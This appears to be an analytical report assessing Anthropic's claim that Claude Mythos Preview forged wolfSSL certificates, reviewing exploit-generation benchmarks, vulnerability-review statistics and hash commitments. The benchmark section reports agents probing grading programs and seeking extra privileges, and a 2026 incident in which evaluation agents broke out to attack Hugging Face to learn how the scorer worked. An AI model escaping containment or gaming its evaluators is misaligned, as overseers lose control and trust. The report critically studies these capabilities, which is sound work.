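This is a claim to have built a working exploit, the fourth of the five steps from a suspicion to a usable attack. To judge it, an outsider would want to know which program accepted the forged certificate, in what configuration and how reliably, and ideally how many attempts the model needed. The announcement includes none of these details, but it promises a full technical analysis "in the coming weeks".

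Eleven days later, Anthropic published its entry for the flaw, which contains its original report to wolfSSL. The report does not include a reproducer (a file or program that triggers the flaw), but readers can ask for one by email. Anthropic is still withholding the document behind its hash commitment, saying that it refers to other flaws that are not yet public. Anthropic does not appear to have published a longer analysis since then, so the promise made in May has been at best partly kept.

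In the entry, Claude and wolfSSL both rate the flaw critical, and the field for an outside security firm's rating is blank. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* has all three ratings for another wolfSSL flaw, which Claude and the outside firm rated high but wolfSSL rated medium. That flaw was nonce reuse with a Korean cipher that needs a separate proprietary library, so few users could have been exposed.

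wolfSSL knows best how its users build the library, and in that case its judgement was the most useful of the three. Since it agreed that CVE-2026-5194 was critical, the missing outside rating does little to weaken the case that the flaw was serious. It matters more for the exploit, because a firm that assessed the flaw might also have tested whether a forged certificate got through.

Anthropic says that it or an outside firm usually reproduces each flaw before reporting it. But in its entry for the nonce flaw, Anthropic states that the finding came from static analysis (examining code without running it) and that nobody had yet reproduced it by running the software. The usual practice therefore does not establish that anyone outside Anthropic saw wolfSSL accept a forgery.

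A second opinion is worth having because Mythos Preview often overrates flaws, according to Anthropic's own statistics. By 22 May, outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported better results from a smaller sample, in which contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports. If the model's report were the only evidence for CVE-2026-5194, there would be a fair chance that the model had overrated the flaw. wolfSSL's confirmation removes most of that doubt, but it does not cover the exploit.

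### How much people contributed

People at Anthropic chose wolfSSL as a target, ran the model on it and handled the report. Beyond that, the division of labour is unclear.

The CVE record credits the discovery to Carlini alone, but Claude's omission probably reflects how the form was filled in rather than who did the work. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reviewed every CVE record that mentioned Anthropic in spring 2026 and found that the wording of credits varies with whoever fills in the form. The credit for a flaw in Bouncy Castle, another cryptographic library, reads "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". At the time, the FreeBSD flaw was the only CVE that VulnCheck could tie to Mythos Preview by name.

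Carlini and colleagues write that the model finds almost all of its vulnerabilities without human help after the first prompt. The wolfSSL flaw may well be one of them, but their statement doesn't cover building exploits, which is a separate task. They stated whether people had helped with the FreeBSD and browser exploits, but Anthropic's announcement does not include this information for wolfSSL. The phrase "constructed an exploit" could describe a model that worked alone or one that a cryptographer guided throughout.

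### wolfSSL's account

wolfSSL published its own version of events under the title *How Claude Mythos Preview helped harden wolfSSL*. It says that Anthropic's findings led to eight CVEs and prompted the release of version 5.9.1. It does not mention an exploit or a forged certificate.

wolfSSL says its existing testing had missed the eight flaws. The company runs automatic tests on every code change, along with fuzzing and static analysis, and has built two AI-based analysis tools, Fenrir and Skoll. Its developers review each other's work, and outside experts also review the roughly two million lines of code. The company also spends thousands of dollars a month on testing with Claude Opus and other models, and says none of them found what Mythos Preview did.

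This is good evidence, since a security company has little reason to advertise that its own tests failed. But it isn't a controlled comparison. wolfSSL does not say which versions of Opus it used, what it asked them to look for or how much computing time they had. Anthropic's researchers are specialists with a scaffold built for this purpose, and they might have found some of the eight with an older model. Because the better model came with a better search, wolfSSL's experience doesn't show how much each contributed.

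The count of eight matches the release notes, which credit one flaw to Carlini and seven to Calif.io, a security firm, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". VulnCheck counts nine because wolfSSL's vulnerability list contains one more with the same credit. These joint credits again do not show how much of the work the people at Calif.io did.

Going by the advisories, two of the eight flaws are memory-corruption flaws, and the other six are errors in how the library applies cryptography, which need not cause a crash. In one of the six, the code that verifies a less common type of signature omitted a check on the signature's values, so a forged signature could pass for any message, much as in the Java flaw of 2022. In another, the library accepted authentication tags that were far too short, which made a false tag much easier to guess. A third provided another way to forge certificates,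 because a function that imitates OpenSSL's interface could accept a chain without checking the signature on the last certificate. wolfSSL says that its normal TLS handshake was not susceptible, so only programs that call this function directly were at risk.

Most of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE found were crashes and memory errors, so the wolfSSL results are better evidence that models can find the sort of logic flaw that leads to forgeries. They don't show that only Mythos Preview can find such flaws. wolfSSL counts 22 CVEs in the release, so more than half came from other people, and it says that many of the reports it received were AI-assisted. One of these other reports described another certificate-validation flaw, in which the library read the rules that limit which names an intermediate CA may sign for but did not enforce some of them.

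wolfSSL still had other errors in its certificate checks after the search, and version 5.9.2 fixed a series of them. Two of the most serious could lead a program to accept a chain that never reached a trusted CA, again only through the functions that imitate OpenSSL. One of the two had been in the code since version 5.7.4, so it was there when Anthropic sent its first report in March. wolfSSL does not name the finder in its list. Mythos Preview may have missed the flaw, or Anthropic may have known of it and reported it later.

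### Independent reproduction and signs of attacks

No named researcher or firm appears to have published a tested reproduction of the forgery. However, the listing for Ahmed's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* (2026) on the search engine Vulners links the flaw to third-party code labelled as an exploit. The code is dated 19 April, eleven days after the patch and more than a month before Anthropic announced its own exploit.

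The label doesn't establish that the code works. If the code does work, someone went from a public patch to an exploit in less than two weeks. That would confirm that attackers could exploit the flaw and make Anthropic's claim more plausible, but it would not show that Mythos Preview had built an exploit or done so without help. Anyone writing exploit code in April also had an advantage over the model, because the patch showed them where the mistake was.

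There is no public sign that anyone has used the flaw in an attack. heise's *Security vulnerability*, a news report on the release, found no indications of attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 21 April, in an assessment that GCVE reproduces. It also judged that attackers could not automate the attack, but that a successful attack would have total technical impact.

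GCVE's record also includes a figure from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the chance of seeing exploitation activity in the next 30 days. On 19 October 2026 the figure was about 0.27%, lower than for roughly four-fifths of all scored vulnerabilities. A flaw with a severity score of 9 or 10 can have such a low figure because EPSS estimates the likelihood of exploitation, not the severity of the flaw.

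The lack of reported attacks is only moderately reassuring. A device that accepts a forged certificate behaves as it would on a normal connection and would not normally log an error, so a careful attack on a few targets could easily go unnoticed. Mass exploitation would be harder to hide, since the attacker would have to redirect every victim's traffic.

### The bypass of 7 April

Carlini and colleagues mentioned another certificate flaw in their post of 7 April, the day before wolfSSL's release. They called it a critical vulnerability that let an attacker bypass certificate authentication, and said it had become public that morning. They did not name the library, but they promised to publish a report and gave a hash commitment for it.

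This flaw was probably in a different library, because the dates fit wolfSSL badly even though the descriptions are very similar. wolfSSL released its fix on 8 April, and the CVE record appeared on the evening of 9 April. The two could still be the same flaw if Carlini and colleagues were referring to the fix itself, since wolfSSL develops its code in public and had finished the fix well before releasing it. If they did mean a different library, Mythos Preview had found critical certificate flaws in at least two libraries by early April, but the public can so far examine only the one in wolfSSL.

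## Tests of how well models build exploits

Anthropic's announcement about wolfSSL describes one success without giving the number of attempts. To measure how often a model can turn a flaw into a working exploit, researchers have to test it on many flaws under the same conditions and count the successes. Anthropic has done this with its own models, and in May 2026 two academic groups published larger tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench. These tests show that models' ability to build exploits rose steeply within a few months, but almost all of the flaws tested involve memory corruption.

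### How a test works

Testers usually start with a known flaw that has since been patched. They give an agent the vulnerable version of the program in an isolated environment, along with information about the flaw, such as a short description, an input that triggers it, or the patch. The agent then has a limited number of hours or actions to make the program do something it should never allow, usually running the attacker's code.

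A model's success rate depends heavily on how much information the tester gives it. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 100 known flaws in web applications. From a description alone, each model produced a working proof of concept for 8 flaws. With the patch and the affected files, GPT-4o succeeded on 21 and DeepSeek-R1 on 34. After the researchers supplied the missing context and gave the models feedback on failed attempts, the figures rose to 68 and 72.

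The scoring method matters just as much. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 17 models draft exploits and another model rate them on eight criteria. This takes little work, but an exploit that looks correct may not run. Stricter tests run the exploit against the real program. Often the tester hides a random string, called a flag, where only a successful attacker could read it, and the agent must submit that string.

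Testers also decide which defences to leave on. Address randomisation puts a program's code and data in unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. A sandbox confines a program, or part of one, so an attacker who takes it over can't reach the rest of the machine. Switching these defences off makes the task much easier than a real attack.

### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

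The sharpest contrast between two models comes from tests on Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the engine. When Anthropic had it try to exploit them, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 according to Chen and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced a working exploit 181 times and gained control of a processor register, a partial success, in 29 further attempts.

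A jump from 2 to 181 is far too large to be luck, but the attempts probably went over the same limited set of flaws many times, so 181 is not a count of different ways into Firefox. The target was a test program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the browser's sandbox or other outer defences, so a real attacker would have had more to get through. Carlini and colleagues also don't say how many attempts Mythos Preview made, so its success rate is unknown.

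In another of Anthropic's tests, the model also has to find the flaws. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It grades the worst crash from each run on five levels, from a basic crash at level 1 to complete control over what the program does next at level 5. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 in about 100, but level 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

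The model took over ten programs in 7,000 runs, or only about one run in 700. However, all ten were fully patched, so the model had found flaws that nobody had fixed, and it took over each program in a single run. The scoring scale has no level for logic flaws, so a model that found a way to forge certificates would get no credit.

The FreeBSD exploit is still Anthropic's clearest published case of a model finding a vulnerability and building a working exploit on its own. Mythos Preview took several hours and scanned hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel. Carlini and colleagues call the exploit relatively straightforward and say the ones they can't yet publish are harder. But Anthropic chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

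In a test on Linux, the model received a list of 100 known memory-corruption flaws from 2024 and 2025 and picked out 40 that looked exploitable. For more than half of those 40, it wrote an exploit that lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine. In a few cases the model referred to exploitation guides published by other people, so some of its success may be due to recall.

Despite these successes, Mythos Preview failed to exploit Linux remotely, even after several thousand scans, and failed to exploit the flaw it found in cloud isolation software. Certificate validation lacks the kernel's layers of defence, so the Linux failures are weak evidence that the model would also fail to forge a certificate.

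### ExploitGym

By spring 2026, the older public tests had become too easy to show differences between the best models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which hid a large gap in exploit building.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on real flaws. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs and libraries, 185 involve V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 involve the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally not the patch. It has two hours to run code with privileges it shouldn't have, read a flag and submit it. A judging agent then checks the record of the run to see whether the exploit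 used the assigned flaw.

| Model | Exploited the assigned flaw | Captured the flag through any flaw | Exploited the assigned flaw with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

With the standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the assigned flaw in about 17% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 in about 13%. Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. Most of the exploits no longer worked, and Mythos Preview's success rate fell to about 5% of all the tasks. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel. It had 22 successes without defences and 8 with them, while Mythos Preview had 12 and 3.

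The two best models often succeeded by exploiting a flaw other than the one they were assigned. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Less often, it dismissed the assigned flaw as useless and searched for another. Wang and colleagues exclude these cases from their main score so that every model faces the same problem, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

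A model can also score low because it stops early or refuses tasks. Opus 4.7 scored below the older Opus 4.6, largely because it tended to stop after judging that a flaw couldn't be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. The companies had switched off their safety filters for the test. When the researchers turned OpenAI's back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit. The table therefore shows roughly what vetted researchers could get from these models in early 2026, which was much more than an ordinary customer could get.

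Two hours was too short to show Mythos Preview's limit. In longer runs, Opus 4.6 stopped improving after half an hour, at about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still building new ones well after two hours. Each model also had only one attempt at each task. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be. Across all the experiments, including the longer ones, the models solved 239 tasks.

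### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) used only 41 flaws, all in V8, but recorded how far each attempt got. It divided the work into 16 steps, grouped into five stages. The agent received the patch but no input that triggers the flaw. It had 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one use of a tool. Every model had three tries at each flaw, and the best result at each stage counted. V8's sandbox and other defences stayed on throughout.

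| Stage, with the number of flaws (of 41) on which the model reached it | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is not very informative, because the patch shows where the flawed code is. The models' results diverge at the sandbox. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, went on to run its own code for 18 of the flaws, while none of the eight public models did so in the main test. GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's agent program, though Cheng and colleagues mention that the public leaderboard lists two.

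A Mythos Preview run cost $204 on average. Including failed runs, the cost was roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a line of attack that Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

Lee and Brumley also ran a version with "nudges", in which the test program automatically sends the model a reminder when it is running out of turns or stops too early. The reminders contain no technical help. Mythos Preview ran its own code for 16 flaws in this version, and for 21 across both versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* both wrongly attribute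 the 21 to a model that received occasional human hints, which makes the result look like weaker evidence of autonomous exploit building than it is.

Both benchmarks tested Mythos Preview on V8 with the sandbox on. It succeeded on 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench and 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. Differences in design probably account for some of the gap. ExploitBench gives the agent the patch and three tries, while ExploitGym normally withholds the patch and allows one try. ExploitBench's flaws come from a list of V8 exploits, whereas many of ExploitGym's come from fuzzing, and a crash found by a fuzzer may not be exploitable. Because results varied this much for the same model and engine, neither figure is a good estimate of how the model would do on another program.

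### How far to trust the scores

Both benchmarks use old flaws, so a model may be recalling them from its training. Lee and Brumley partly address this by requiring each exploit to work in three rounds, with the memory layout and secret values changed between rounds. An address copied from a published exploit would fail. Their audit of the main test flagged 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit for those addresses. The models could still use techniques learned in training, as a human expert would.

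ExploitGym's use of a judging agent leaves a little more room for error. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human reviewers on 58 runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the reviewers every time, while the one based on Claude twice wrongly accepted an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge assessed the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high. The sources also differ slightly on instructions, as Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, while Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file. Neither the judge's errors nor the extra file could account for the gap of 157 to 15 between the two Claude models.

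Lee and Brumley's audit found 19 cases in which an agent looked for information about the grading program or tried to gain extra privileges on the machine. The restrictions held in all of them.

Containment failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anyone who tests exploit building therefore has to assume that the agent may use the same skills against the test environment and systems outside it.

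### Newer models

The ExploitGym and ExploitBench papers date from May 2026 and don't cover models released since. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, so the scores above are best read as a record of spring 2026. Apart from the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks, most public evidence on later models comes from tests with other targets.

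*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI has used for GPT-5.6. It contains 344 flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, and the model has to produce an input that triggers each one. GPT-5.5 did best in the paper, at 58%, while GLM-5, a model that anyone can download, solved 13 of the 344. A high score for a newer model wouldn't establish that it can build exploits, because triggering a flaw is only a proof of concept. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of 41 flaws but exploited none of them in the main test.

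The security firm Hacktron ran an informal test in autumn 2026, described in *php2shell*. It gave five models a working exploit for PHP, the language behind most websites, and asked them to adapt it to one particular server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. The other three, all open models, failed. GLM 5.3 got the exploit to work locally but not against the remote server, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the first step.

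DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was close to the top on a different test. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gives results for 100 private exercises built around flaws in websites and their programming interfaces, in which the agent sees no source code. As of 25 November, Claude Opus 5 had solved 22, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 21 and GPT-5.6 Sol 12. On Hacktron's test, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above DeepSeek. That test covers a single server, so its results are limited evidence, but a model's rank on one type of exploit seems to be a poor guide to its rank on another.

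### From browser flaws to forged certificates

ExploitGym includes flaws in OpenSSL, but they are memory-safety flaws, and only code execution counts as success. An agent that got OpenSSL to accept a forged certificate for a bank would score nothing, because it still couldn't read the flag. ExploitBench covers a single browser engine, and Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that his results wouldn't necessarily carry over to a flaw in a web application.

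Exploiting a memory bug and forging a certificate both require an agent to understand unfamiliar code and persist through repeated failures, and Mythos Preview is clearly good at this. But after finding the missing check, a forger still has to construct a certificate that passes all the others, which may need some mathematics and has little to do with memory layout.

Some of ExploitBench's flaws require reasoning about what code means. V8 translates JavaScript into machine code as the program runs, and a mistake in the translation may make the program do the wrong thing without crashing. Lee and Brumley report that the public models made almost no progress on flaws of this type, while Mythos Preview exploited three of them. This is modest evidence that Mythos Preview's ability extends to flaws without an obvious symptom, although these exploits also ended by corrupting memory.

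Smart contracts are a closer comparison. These blockchain programs hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules, and attackers typically exploit a mistake in the rules. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* describes EVMbench, a benchmark of 120 such flaws by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of them, at a time when the best models could rarely exploit a memory flaw. Finding the flaw was the hard part, since hints about where to look raised the success rate for exploits from 63% to 96%.

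Anthropic's smart-contract test has only 12 tasks, all based on thefts reported after the models' training data ends. Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview, given eight tries at each task, was the only model to exploit all 12, in simulated thefts totalling $35 million. Certificate flaws are probably more like smart-contract flaws than browser flaws, because the hard part is mostly spotting the missing rule. If so, the low ExploitGym scores with defences on may underestimate how well models would do at forgery. But smart contracts are short, and a certificate library has far more code, which makes a flaw easier to miss.

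Researchers have also begun to build tests around web flaws that don't corrupt memory. *Ulysses* (2026) introduces WebExploitGym, a set of 25 web flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026. An exploit succeeds if it produces one of eight observable effects on the running application. The set covers only web applications, but the method could be extended to certificate validation, since accepting a forged certificate is also an observable effect.

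AICrypto, a 2025 benchmark, tests cryptographic skill with multiple-choice questions, mathematical proofs and "capture the flag" puzzles, in which someone has deliberately built a weakness into a small piece of cryptographic code. It measures knowledge and mathematical reasoning that a forger might need. But unlike the puzzles, which always have a solution and contain little irrelevant code, a real library is huge and may have no exploitable flaw. Mythos Preview's work on HAWK and AES shows that it can do original cryptanalysis with researchers' help, but that is also a different task from finding a missing check.

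None of these tests measures whether a model can forge a certificate that a real library accepts, and no public benchmark appears to do so. A tester could easily score such a benchmark by creating a new CA, keeping its private key secret, and checking whether the unmodified library accepts a certificate that the CA never signed. Finding enough flaws would be harder, because few libraries have had one that allows outright forgery. The best-known cases, such as Apple's "goto fail" and the Java flaw of 2022, have been described so often that any current model has probably read how they work. A tester could instead plant new flaws in a copy of a library, but people tend to plant mistakes that they already know how to look for.

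## How to judge a claim that a model built a working exploit

No public benchmark tests certificate forgery, so anyone judging Anthropic's claim about wolfSSL has to rely on the evidence published with it. The table lists the questions an assessor should ask, the evidence that would answer each, and what is public about the wolfSSL claim.

| Question | What would answer it | Public evidence on the wolfSSL forgery |
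|---|---|---|
| Did the real library accept the forgery? | A recorded run against an official release, with its build options | None |
| Who reproduced it? | A named outsider who ran the exploit | wolfSSL confirmed the flaw, but no named outsider has confirmed the exploit |
| What did people contribute? | Full transcripts, with every human message | None |
| What did the failed runs cost? | The number of attempts and the total spending | None |
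| Could the model have remembered the answer? | Evidence that the flaw was unpublished when the model trained | Good, since wolfSSL's own testing had missed the flaw |
| Would an earlier model, a cheaper one or a specialist have done as well? | The same task with the same tools and budget | Three attempts each by two earlier models, at finding the flaw only |

### Real software and test programs

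A test program can pass a library input that no ordinary connection would. CVE-2026-5447, one of Mythos Preview's lesser wolfSSL findings, is in code that an ordinary handshake never reaches. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl*, a malicious certificate could make the library write past the end of a buffer. This happens only in builds with several optional features, and only when a program reads a stranger's certificate and then re-encodes or re-signs it, as tools that intercept TLS connections do. Claude rated the flaw high, while wolfSSL and the outside security firm both rated it medium, probably because so few programs were exposed.

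To verify the forgery, an assessor would want to see a complete program, built from an official wolfSSL release, connect to a server and accept the forged certificate. The flaw affects only certain combinations of algorithms, so the assessor would also want to know whether the build used wolfSSL's default options, a real product's settings or options the tester chose. An exploit that needs unusual options can still be genuine, but it threatens fewer devices.

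Two control tests would help. The same program should reject an ordinary certificate with a bad signature, which would rule out a test client that accepts anything because its checks are switched off. The patched version of wolfSSL should also reject the forgery, which would confirm that the attack depends on this flaw. Cheng and colleagues explain that ExploitBench already uses the second control for its easier steps, comparing how the vulnerable and patched programs behave.

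### Who has checked the result

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has reviewed and confirmed, but that does not always mean somebody ran the code. Like the nonce flaw, wolfSSL's flaw with short authentication tags (CVE-2026-5500) was found through static analysis alone, and nobody had yet reproduced it by running the software, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl*. wolfSSL still fixed both flaws.

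Anthropic nevertheless records the outside firm's verdict on the nonce flaw as "true positive". The firm may have run its own test later. If it did not, a "true positive" verdict can rest on reading the code alone, even though Anthropic (2026) says on its disclosure dashboard that the firms reproduce each issue.

Reading the code can show that a check is missing, but it is much weaker evidence that an exploit works, because another check may still reject a forged certificate.

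Asking another model for a second opinion adds little. HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports, had three models judge the same known flaws and took the majority verdict. This barely improved the results because the models tended to be wrong about the same cases. Running the exploit avoids this problem because the target library either accepts the exploit's certificate or rejects it.

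### What the review figures measure

Anthropic's review statistics measure whether the flaws the model reported were real and how severe they were, not how often its exploits work. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 reports rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% described real flaws but only 62.4% kept a high or critical rating, so the reviewers downgraded about three in ten of the real flaws.

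The earlier figure of 89% from Carlini and colleagues measures something different from the 62.4%. It is the share of 198 reports to which contractors gave exactly the same severity as the model, whatever that severity was. Suppose a model rates 50 flaws high and 50 medium, and reviewers accept every medium rating but lower 11 of the high ones. Exact agreement is then 89%, although the reviewers upheld only 39 of the 50 high ratings (78%). Exact agreement is stricter in another respect, because it counts a flaw that reviewers move from critical to high as a disagreement, while the 62.4% would still include that flaw. The two figures therefore can't show whether the model's judgement got better or worse between April and May.

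How the 198 reports were selected matters more than their number, which AI Productivity's *Anthropic's 'Thousands of Zero-Days' Claim Rests on 198 Manual Reviews* says is too small to support a claim about thousands of flaws. If the 198 were a random sample, the true rate of agreement would probably be between 85% and 93%. But if reviewers received the most convincing reports first, even a much larger sample would be misleading.

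The same doubt applies to Anthropic's projection. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws high or critical, and Anthropic multiplied this by 62.4% to estimate that nearly 3,900 deserved the rating. This assumes that the ratings in the unchecked reports are as accurate as those in the checked ones. Across all severities, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

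By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates from all of Anthropic's models and confirmed 94.2%. The confirmed candidates include duplicates of known bugs and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. It had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an outside check, and knew of 629 patches.

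Maintainers rate findings as less severe than the model does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) reports that, of the findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers usually know best how people use their software, but they may also prefer not to advertise a critical flaw. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies because Anthropic doesn't publish the metrics behind the ratings, as Garrity (2026) complains in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

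Garrity also doubts how large a share of the findings are real flaws, because Anthropic's public ledger then contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). These counts are weak evidence of false alarms because editing a record creates a new entry and withdraws the old one, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are better evidence. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos Preview, of which three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. But five findings from one very heavily tested project can't establish a general rate of false alarms.

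### What a hash commitment proves

Anthropic cannot publish the details of an unpatched flaw, so it publishes a hash commitment. It writes a record of the finding, computes the record's digest with the SHA-3-512 hash function, and lists the digest in its ledger. After Anthropic releases the record, anyone can recompute the digest and check it against the one in the ledger.

The record for CVE-2026-5447, the buffer flaw that wolfSSL rated medium, is already public. To check it, a reader downloads the record, which has its fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, and runs it through SHA-3-512. The resulting 128-character string should begin with 1bab7d8c and match the one in the ledger. A match shows that the record is the one Anthropic committed to, because a later edit, such as changing Claude's rating from "high" to "low", would produce a different string.

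Eight of this record's 15 fields are empty, including the description, the location of the flaw and the fingerprint of a proof of concept. The other seven show only that Claude found a certain type of buffer overflow in wolfSSL and rated it high, and that somebody logged it on 27 March. So almost any buffer overflow of that type in wolfSSL would fit the record. Anthropic's page about the flaw has a detailed report, but the digest doesn't cover it.

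A commitment proves that a record existed by the time outsiders could first see its digest. Anthropic dates this one to 27 March, but the date comes from its own files, and the company says such dates can be earlier than the day it computed the digest. The ledger opened on 22 May, more than six weeks after wolfSSL's patch, so unless Anthropic had already published the digest elsewhere, the commitment can't prove that Anthropic knew of the flaw in March. The release notes of 8 April, in which wolfSSL thanks Anthropic and its partners, are better evidence of that. The commitment for the nonce flaw is no more useful, because Anthropic dates it to the same day as the patch.

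Anthropic is still withholding the record for the certificate forgery, so nobody can check it against its digest. When the company releases the record, it may include the fingerprint of a proof-of-concept file. The fingerprint would show that Anthropic had the file by a certain date, but somebody would have to run the file against wolfSSL to find out whether it works.

### Human help, failed runs and memorisation

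Complete transcripts are the best evidence of what people contributed, because even a full prompt can be misleading without a record of how it was produced. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to look for the published flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The prompts specified which lines of a file the agent should read, which looks like a strong hint from someone who knew the answer. People had chosen the file, but Vidoc explains that the same model had chosen the lines in an earlier planning step, when it divided the whole file into pieces.

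The security company Tenable spent over 500 hours testing Mythos Preview and concluded in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the model can strengthen a security programme when it has the right harness and expert oversight, but can't run one by itself. If experts closely supervised the work on the wolfSSL exploit, the result is still impressive, but it doesn't show that an unskilled attacker could do the same.

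The cost of an exploit should include the failed runs. If each run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$. If a run costs $20 and one in 500 succeeds, an exploit costs $10,000 on average, but a report that counted only the successful run would put it at $20. Anthropic has published neither the cost per run nor the success rate for wolfSSL. The costs it gave for OpenBSD cover only the search for flaws.

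Mythos Preview is very unlikely to have memorised the wolfSSL flaw, because nobody appears to have published it before Anthropic's report. Memorisation is a bigger problem for later tests, because a model trained after April 2026 may have read wolfSSL's advisory. If such a model finds the flaw, that is weak evidence that it could have done so without the advisory.

Testers can test a model on flaws that became public after its training data ends, as Anthropic did in its smart-contract test. They can also check whether the model used a technique that nobody had published. In ExploitBench, a model used an attack that Lee, one of the benchmark's authors, had dismissed as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that no public information existed on this technique. The model's exploit also worked almost every time, while the public ones for the same flaw worked only some of the time.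 For this one flaw, the model seems to have done better than human experts' published work.

### Whether smaller models can find the same flaws

Sceptics mainly argue that Mythos Preview's results depend less on the model than on the system around it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the code behind two of Anthropic's best-known findings. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model fully explained it. Fort concludes that a good system can use cheap models to search everywhere, and that this may find more flaws than a single brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

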